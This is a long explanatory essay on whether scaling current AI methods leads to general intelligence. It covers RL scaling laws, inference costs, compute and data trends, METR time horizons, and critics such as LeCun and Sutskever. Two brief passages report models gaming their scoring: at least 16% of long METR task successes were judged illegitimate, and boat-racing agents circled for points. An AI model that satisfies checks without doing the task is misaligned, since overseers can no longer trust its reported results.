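In RL, developers care about how often the model solves its tasks, not how well it predicts text. This pass rate can't exceed 100%, so its curve has to level off somewhere. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) finding out where. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

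$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $R_{\max}$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $s$ the steepness of the curve. If $s$ is 1, the model makes 91% of its possible gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at a hundred times, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 8 percentage points.

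In the largest experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was trained on math problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The ceiling on accuracy depended on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer raised it from 52% to 61%, while many other popular adjustments only got the model to the same ceiling sooner. Some recipes that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones.

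The formula behind these ceilings assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. Developers keep changing both, so the ceilings are not limits on RL in general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, notes that in the same experiments a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. But RL is harder to forecast than pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most training runs stop well before the curve flattens, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as an S-curve. Both gave reliable predictions up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable ones in coding and planning. By comparison, the laws for pretraining had held over factors of a million.

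### Is longer reasoning too expensive?

Developers can also improve results by giving a model more compute while it answers, called test-time compute. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Toby Ord, 2025) compares this with using more compute for reinforcement learning (RL), based on charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On a set of competition math problems, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much compute. A chart for the next model, o3, roughly fit this pattern.

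Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that 1,000 times more test-time compute helps about as much as 100 times more training compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, six rather than three, matching the jump would take a million times more RL compute.

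Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first only because RL started so small. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, RL used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. If a developer increases RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. Now that RL and similar late stages have reached that size, further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which adds to a company's costs every time someone uses the model. Ord worried that developers "may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

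Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument but disputes the numbers. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis of the o1 charts, so Ord was reading slopes from a few unlabeled points. Better methods could also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, models trained with the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as those trained with a common older one. RL also lets models do some tasks that they couldn't do before, however long they reasoned.

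Epoch AI's other objection is that high running costs don't last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones and chips improve. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, a model needed 43 million tokens of output in April 2025, and a newer one needed 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of three in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. The trend may overstate the ability of the cheaper models, because they tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

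Ord's exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, but he was right that RL could no longer be scaled up at almost no cost. How much running costs matter depends on what a forecaster is predicting. If a company built a system that could do any office job at 50 times the cost of a human worker, it would be too expensive to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows up to five times the human cost. If costs kept falling at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the system would meet that definition after 12 to 17 months. Falling costs would help less with abilities that no model yet has at any price.

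### Ten times a year

To estimate how fast effective compute grows, Genewein and colleagues multiply three rates of growth that have each held for about a decade or longer:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as the year before, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 11 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They warn that every factor is uncertain, especially the gain from algorithms, which a newer estimate they cite puts at six times a year instead of three.

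The table shows what happens if one factor stops growing. The last column gives the time needed for a millionfold increase in computing power, which would halve the loss under the scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 11.25 times | 5.7 years |
| Chips stop improving | 7.5 times | 6.9 years |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 times | 9.2 years |
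| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75 times | 10.5 years |
| All continue, with the higher estimate for algorithms | 22.5 times | 4.4 years |

Even if spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow about fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues apply a similar rate to the cost of running today's AI, so a job that costs $1 billion in computing now would cost about $250,000 in six years. This is one reason to doubt that AI progress would stop if investors lost interest.

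The calculation treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so flat spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too. AI help with research could speed it up.

Effective compute and ability can grow at different rates. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each new ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, AI gains one new ability a year. If abilities grow in proportion to compute, they also multiply tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can tell which is closer to the truth.

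### Chips, power and money

Hardware now seems to be growing somewhat more slowly than its ten-year trend. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. This estimate covers both better chips and more of them, so it should be compared with the ten-year trend of $1.5 \times 2.5 = 3.75$. Replacing 3.75 with 2.5 would lower the growth of effective compute from 11.25-fold to 7.5-fold a year. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

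Computing capacity has grown faster at the largest sites than across the industry as a whole. Epoch AI reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3 times a year. The biggest training runs could therefore stay close to the old trend for a while, even as the industry falls behind it.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

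Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch AI projected in August that the Colossus 2 data center would eventually have as much computing power as 1.8 million H100 chips and cost $58 billion. As an illustration, if the cost of the largest site then multiplied by 2.5 each year, it would reach about $145 billion after one year, $360 billion after two and $900 billion after three, which few companies could pay.

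Some of the richest companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can spend beyond that by borrowing or selling shares, as long as lenders and investors expect AI to earn the money back. If AI revenue grows because models take over a lot more paid work, companies can afford much larger data centers. If it doesn't, the 2.5 in the formula could drop toward 1 within a few years.

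### When does the text run out?

If model size and data grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, data has to grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. One of their projections puts the best amount of training data at about 27 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, and 292 trillion for one with ten trillion. People don't write new text that fast, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that developers will exhaust high-quality human text later this decade.

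Earlier warnings that text would run out came too soon. Patel's Skeptic said in December 2023 that good text would run out the next year, and that AGI would need about 100,000 times more than was available. The Skeptic also objected that nobody had shown RL could give a model new abilities rather than bring out existing ones. The reasoning models that followed greatly weakened that objection. Images, audio and video can add to the supply of data, but people can't produce those fast enough either.

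The main alternative is for AI to produce the data. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse, because each generation also learns the previous one's mistakes. Training works better if something improves or checks the output first. A developer can let a model reason at length about a problem, or attempt it a hundred times, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way. It searched many moves ahead, learned to choose the moves the search had found, and searched again from a stronger starting point.

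Practice environments extend this to whole tasks. A model acts in a simulated office, program or game, and its attempts become training data. One DeepMind project automatically generated a huge variety of simple tasks and trained a single agent on them. With a good enough simulator, more compute produces more data, so the data shortage becomes a matter of how much compute is available. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data could slow progress without stopping it, although they can't rule out a serious slowdown.

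Like RL in general, this works best where a program can check the results. A two-year lawsuit or the patients on a hospital ward would be very hard to simulate, and a developer who tried would first need to know how the people involved would behave.

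## Why do some researchers think current methods are enough?

The scaling formulas contain no term for general intelligence, so anyone who expects current methods to reach AGI needs another reason to think more compute will lead there. Optimists mostly give four reasons: the history of AI research, the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, a mathematical theory in which intelligence is mostly prediction, and the poor record of past claims about what AI would never do.

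### The bitter lesson

In the 1970s, researchers who wanted a computer to diagnose bacterial infections asked doctors how they did it and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. This left out any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words, as *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* points out in the publication Transformer. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that projects like this, which build in what people already know, keep losing in the long run to general methods that can use ever more computing power, above all search and learning. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge often helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.

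Patel's invented Believer also argues from biology. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. Evolution may therefore have reached human intelligence largely by scaling up a design that already worked, though people also differ from other primates in having language and culture.

Genewein and colleagues state the argument more abstractly. Learning is a search through possible models for one that fits the data, and planning is a search through possible futures for a good one. If intelligence is mostly search, more compute allows more search and so produces more intelligence.

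The weak step is from more compute to usefully more search. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that looks $n$ moves ahead by brute force has to examine about $35^n$ positions. A thousand times more computing power lets it look only

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 35} \approx 1.9$$

moves further, which is one move by each player. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, chess included. The breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate who is winning so that the program can ignore most continuations. Somebody had to invent those improvements. The history of AI is therefore good evidence for compute combined with a steady supply of new ideas, and weaker evidence for compute alone.

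Sutton himself doubts that language models are the kind of method his essay recommends. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write, and that they have no goal in the world that would let experience show whether they are right or wrong. On this view, human text is one more form of built-in human knowledge, and systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that depend on it. David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, is pursuing this approach. According to Transformer, he raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data.

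Defenders of current methods can reply that language models now learn from experience, since RL has become a large part of their training. But most of what the models know still comes from text, and RL mostly refines how they reason with it. Someone can fully accept the bitter lesson and still expect other methods to overtake language models.

### How METR measures progress

Researchers can extrapolate a trend without a theory of intelligence, but they need a measurement that has risen steadily and is meaningful outside the test. The most popular candidate is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

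Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which takes four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
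4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are shorter. Both refer to human time. A model with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task in one hour, or give up after ten minutes.

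METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and found that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, though recent models had improved faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

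A work week is much longer than the 12 hours Huxiu reported for Astra in September. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 12 hours as METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, so Huxiu may have used an older number.

Even people who follow this trend closely have underestimated it. In January, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

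### When would AI manage a month-long project?

If the horizon is $h$ today and doubles every $d$ months, it reaches a length $T$ after

$$d \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{h}\right)$$

months. Take a work week as 40 hours and a work month as 160. That is two doublings, or 7.2 months at the newest rate. The table counts from Astra's release in September 2026 and also shows the older, slower rate.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
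|---|---|---|
| One-month project, 50% success | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| One-month project, 80% success | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| One-year project (2,000 hours), 50% success | May 2028 | December 2029 |

The 80% row assumes that time horizons at 50% success are still about ten times as long as those at 80%. Huxiu gives figures of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, and Metavert reports that the two trends run nearly parallel. If the gap is still tenfold, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about four hours at 80%.

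The starting value could be badly wrong without changing these dates much. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that were longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with various errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates by four months at the faster rate. None of the errors tested changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

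A change in the doubling time would matter far more, and there are reasons to expect one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend line that includes models from the easier range may overstate how fast progress will be on longer tasks.

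According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the recorded successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, because the model had satisfied the scoring without properly doing the task.

### What a time horizon leaves out

A program can check the results of METR's main tasks, but in November METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. A time horizon measured on bug fixes is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI can choose a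 company's next research direction.

A 50% horizon implies little about how well a model can do work that has to be right nearly every time. If the 50% horizon is ten times as long as the 80% horizon, the formula above puts the 99% horizon of the same 40-hour model at about 70 seconds. That figure is only a rough illustration, because a few faulty tasks would distort the measurement at such high success rates.

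Real work is messier too, and companies have begun to measure how AI performs on it. OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. Completing 46% of tasks that take a few hours is still far from completing 50% of tasks that take a week.

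Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would be weaker evidence for skeptics than it seems, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, and real work would lag the benchmark trend by only 18 months. Naam also found stronger evidence for skeptics: OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This record covers only five months at one company, but if the gap keeps widening, the dates in the table apply to benchmark tasks and not to jobs.

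### From prediction to general intelligence

Genewein and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to think that pretraining is on the right track. It starts with an ideal predictor and ends with something like a modern language model:

1. The ideal predictor considers every computer program that could be generating the data. It gives more weight to shorter programs, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Its prediction is the weighted average of what the programs predict. On average over all computable sources, weighted in this way, no other method makes smaller errors.
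2. An agent can use this predictor to plan. It predicts the consequences of each course of action and takes the one with the highest expected reward. The resulting agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.
3. No real computer can run either of them, but a neural network can learn to approximate the ideal predictor by reducing its prediction error on data from very many sources.
4. Pretraining on much of the internet does roughly that. Adding planning, through RL or search at test time, could then turn the predictor into a general agent.

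The third step is the least obvious, and a small example helps. Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a machine that always prints 1, and the other half from a machine that prints 0 or 1 at random. The network has just read 1, 1, 1. The first machine always produces that sequence and the second does so one time in eight, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the first. The best probability to give to another 1 is

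$$\frac{8}{9} \times 1 + \frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{17}{18} \approx 94\%.$$

Training pushes the network toward this answer because any other would give it a higher average error. The network then behaves as if it had inferred which machine produced its input, although nobody programmed it to infer anything and its parameters stay fixed while it reads. For internet text, the "machines" are the people, rules and events that produced the words. A network that could infer the laws behind a physics problem would predict the solution better than one that had memorized similar problems.

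A network sometimes learns the process behind its data. In 2022, researchers trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. But Transformer also describes a later experiment in which models predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, even though the map implicit in their activity contained many impossible routes. A model can evidently predict very well without learning the true structure.

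Genewein and colleagues believe the theory gives some support to the idea that the current paradigm could reach even superintelligence without meeting a fundamental obstacle. They count active research on continual learning and world models as part of that paradigm, so they are defending current methods plus additions. They also call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive" and don't rule out that fundamental shortcomings will appear soon. The theory assumes a sufficiently expressive network and a sufficiently powerful training method. It does not specify how much compute would be enough, and brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing amounts for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately show an engineer how to build a combustion engine.

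The last step of the argument seems the weakest. An agent has to know what its own actions would cause, and it may not be able to learn that from reading about other people's actions. Genewein and colleagues mention this limit in passing. Suppose a model reads hospital records in which patients who got a certain drug died more often. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may have given it only to the sickest patients for reasons they didn't write down. More records of the same kind would improve the model's predictions but wouldn't settle whether to prescribe the drug. Experiments could, and RL lets a model run them, but only in environments that developers can build or safely let it use.

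### The record of failed limits

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he thought a text-trained model would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, so even a vastly larger model would miss it. Within a year, GPT-4 could correctly say what happens to the object. Patel also lists things that the psychologist Steven Pinker said this type of neural network could not do with the rules of language, and that GPT-4 seemed at first glance able to do. Patel's Skeptic pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve only 1.7% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Three years later, METR was testing models on software tasks that take people a week.

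Supporters of scaling argue from this record that critics were as confident about the old limits as they now are about the remaining ones, and that more training overcame the old ones. Patel's Believer asks why there would be a hard ceiling between mediocre and advanced reasoning when models had passed every earlier stage without hitting one. Skeptics have no very good answer, but they can reply that overcoming some earlier limits took more than scaling up the same methods. Models became good at long mathematical proofs after developers added large-scale RL, and Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on OpenAI's memory features. The record shows that researchers are good at extending their methods, but it doesn't show that any fixed set of methods is enough.

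People also remember failed forecasts more easily than correct ones, and optimists have made many that failed. In the late 1950s, the New York Times described the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see, write and reproduce itself. Judging each side by its bad forecasts would leave neither with much credibility.

A more serious problem is that a system can do well on a test without the general ability a person would need, as Chollet argued about chess. Patel's Skeptic drew questions at random from the MMLU exam and found that most could be answered by looking up a fact. The best models of late 2026 are much harder to dismiss, but there is still a gap between their test scores and their general ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.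 None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

When a model passes a test that a critic said it would fail, the critic was wrong about the test but may still be right that the model lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. But a critic who responds to each passed test by proposing another, without ever saying what result would change their mind, is no longer making a prediction.

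### What do the optimists think is enough?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to the view that scaling current methods is enough, with few additions. In 2023 he told Patel that he did not expect a shortage of data to block progress, because developers could draw on many sources and generate more. In January 2025 he said he was more confident than ever that powerful AI was two to three years away. In February 2026 he told Patel that since 2017 he had held the hypothesis that a few ingredients, such as compute, data, training time and a scalable objective, matter far more than clever techniques. He applies this hypothesis to RL as well as pretraining, and he thought that continual learning might not be a separate barrier.

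OpenAI's leaders are pursuing an indirect route to AGI, in which current methods produce an automated researcher that helps find whatever those methods lack. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that OpenAI has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI also recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, according to the publication *Transformer*.

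Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argued in 2025 that four things were driving progress: larger base models, reinforcement learning that teaches them to reason, longer thinking, and software that lets them work as agents. He expected all four to continue until at least 2028, with algorithms improving at their usual rate. He thought this might produce systems good enough to speed up AI research, but that AI might instead remain a tool because it never learned to handle long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context. Since spending could not keep growing at the same pace much beyond 2030, he expected either AGI by about then or a marked slowdown.

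Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, partly agrees that current methods are enough. In a podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", but he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

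## Why do others think something is still missing?

Researchers who doubt scaling think today's methods leave something out, though few expect models to stop improving. They disagree about what is missing. Yann LeCun thinks models don't understand the physical world. Rich Sutton and David Silver want machines that learn from the results of their own actions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models generalize too poorly from their training data. Other critics object that models stop learning when training ends, or doubt that they can have new ideas. Evidence on whether models can have new ideas has grown considerably in the past year, because AI settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics in the fall of 2026.

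### LeCun's objection to predicting everything

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computing, for his work on neural networks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, and considers language models a dead end. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that he said language models do well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences. Most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict.

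At the end of November, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported his view that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A large language model trains on about $10^{14}$ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has received

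$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

through the eyes alone. This is a weak argument about intelligence, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent without any of that data. It also applies only to text, while the leading models already train on images, sound and video too.

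LeCun has a better argument about learning from video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, because there are only about 100,000 of them. No network can do that for every possible next second of video, and much of the detail is unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Suppose a ball is about to hit a post and is equally likely to bounce left or right. A network that must draw a single picture, and is penalized for each wrong pixel, does best by drawing a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball can only go one way.

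His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of what will happen instead of the raw data:

1. An encoder network turns what the system can see, $x$, into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
2. A second encoder does the same for something the system can't see yet, $y$, such as the next few seconds.
3. A predictor network estimates the summary of $y$ from the summary of $x$. In a robot, it also takes account of the action $a$ that the robot is considering.
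4. Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one:

$$\text{error} = \lVert P(E(x), a) - E'(y) \rVert$$

Here $E$ and $E'$ are the two encoders and $P$ is the predictor. The encoders can learn to ignore the leaves and keep the position of the ball. But they could also produce the same numbers for every scene, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything. One common safeguard is to make $E'$ a copy of $E$ that changes more slowly.

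Transformer reports that a robot running V-JEPA 2, a version Meta built, could move particular objects on command without having seen them before. To choose an action, the robot predicts the results of many actions and picks the one that should bring it closest to the goal. Advocates hope that a more abstract version could plan a product launch the same way, by breaking it into steps and predicting the effect of each. So far this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

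World models would also need scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose ones are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", meaning about as far along as language models were in 2019. Improving them as much as GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 would take far more data. The most useful kind is scarce, so some startups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking or doing laundry.

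### Do language models form world models anyway?

If predicting text well enough requires a network to model the world behind the text, LeCun's alternative may be unnecessary. The two experiments people cite most often, one with the board game Othello and one with the streets of New York, seem to support opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Kenneth Li and colleagues, who ran the Othello experiment, trained simple classifiers to identify the positions of the black and white pieces using only the network's internal activity. The classifiers were nearly always right, but that doesn't prove that the network used this information. So the researchers altered the activity to represent a slightly different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, so its predictions evidently depended in part on its representation of the board.

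Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained the New York models, which predicted taxi directions almost perfectly despite the impossible streets in their implicit map. But these flaws mattered when the researchers closed about 1% of the streets. The share of trips that a model completed fell from nearly 100% to about 67%, whereas a driver with an accurate map would have gone around the closures.

The training data partly explains this. Taxis take sensible routes, so a model can predict those routes well without learning the streets they avoid. Models trained on random routes through the same city handled street closures much better. The New York result is therefore a good reason to distrust high accuracy on familiar cases, but it doesn't prove that transformers can't form accurate world models. It also suggests that letting a model act, make mistakes and recover from them could help.

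### Learning without human data

Sutton and Silver would go further and have a machine learn almost everything by acting. Sutton, who objects that language models only imitate people, described an alternative mathematically with Andrew Barto in the 1980s. In temporal difference learning, a system keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward it can expect from each situation $s$, and corrects that estimate after every step:

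$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

- $s'$ is the situation after the step, and $r$ is any reward received on the way.
- $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.
- $\alpha$ sets how large each correction is.

Suppose a chess program gives itself a 50% chance of winning, and one move later its estimate is 70%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. It has learned before the game is over and without a human example. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system seems to work in much the same way.

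Silver's AlphaZero used related methods to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, without studying any human games. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to develop general intelligence in a similar way. He is betting that learning from experience can go further because it isn't limited to what people already know. He doesn't predict that language models will fail, and when he announced the company, he wrote that other forms of AI "will succeed in my absence".

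AlphaZero had two advantages that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. One was a perfect simulator, in which it could play millions of games. The other was that even random players sometimes checkmate each other, so a beginner gets some reward to learn from. A beginner at programming would get none. If a short program has 20 tokens and each could be any of 100,000, a random attempt is right about once in

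$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$$

tries. Many different programs would do the job, but nowhere near enough to make random attempts worthwhile. Pretraining on human text solves this problem, because the model's first attempts are already sensible enough that some of them succeed.

Outside games, somebody also has to define the reward. In OpenAI's early days, its researchers watched agents in a boat-racing game drive in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. The same mistake would be dangerous in an agent that ran a hospital. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads the nonprofit Convergent Research, told Transformer that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values. He thinks we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercializing those models first. If he is right, companies have a safety reason to keep training on human data, even if learning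 from experience alone would eventually produce a more capable system.

### How much practice should a learner need?

Sutskever helped show the power of scale in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognized images far better than its rivals. He now divides the field's recent history into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and thinks that it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In November 2025 he told Patel that poor generalization is the most fundamental problem with current models. He compared a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He said that models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

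Sutskever used poor generalization to explain why models do better on tests than at work. Developers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, and a model that generalizes poorly gets better at those tasks without getting much better at anything else.

Driving gives a rough idea of the difference. Florida requires learners to log 50 hours of supervised practice, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Self-driving cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, have covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, according to Transformer. The real miles alone are more than 130,000 times the learner's total, yet the cars still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason.

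The comparison is unfair to the machine, because a 16-year-old has already spent years learning how objects move, and evolution prepared people for that. Marblestone suggests that people may be better than machines only at learning things relevant to human life. Sutskever answers that people also learn mathematics and programming from little practice, though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

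A better reply is that inefficient training can produce an efficient learner. GPT-6 Astra's training was extremely inefficient by human standards, but its learning within each ARC-AGI-3 game was not. However, those games are much simpler than a profession.

Inefficient training may not matter much to a business. Waymo has to collect its 200 million miles of driving only once, and every car can then use what the system learned. The problem is more serious where nobody can collect much data, as with a rare disease or a negotiation between two particular governments.

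### Why do trained weights stay fixed?

A model's parameters, or weights, could in principle keep changing as people use it. The main technical obstacle is that the same weights serve many purposes, so training on something new can damage something old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens even in a network with two weights that multiplies two inputs by them and adds the results:

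$$\text{output} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Suppose the network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, and its weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. A user now teaches it that (1, 0) should give 3. Only $w_1$ affects that answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4 instead of 2.

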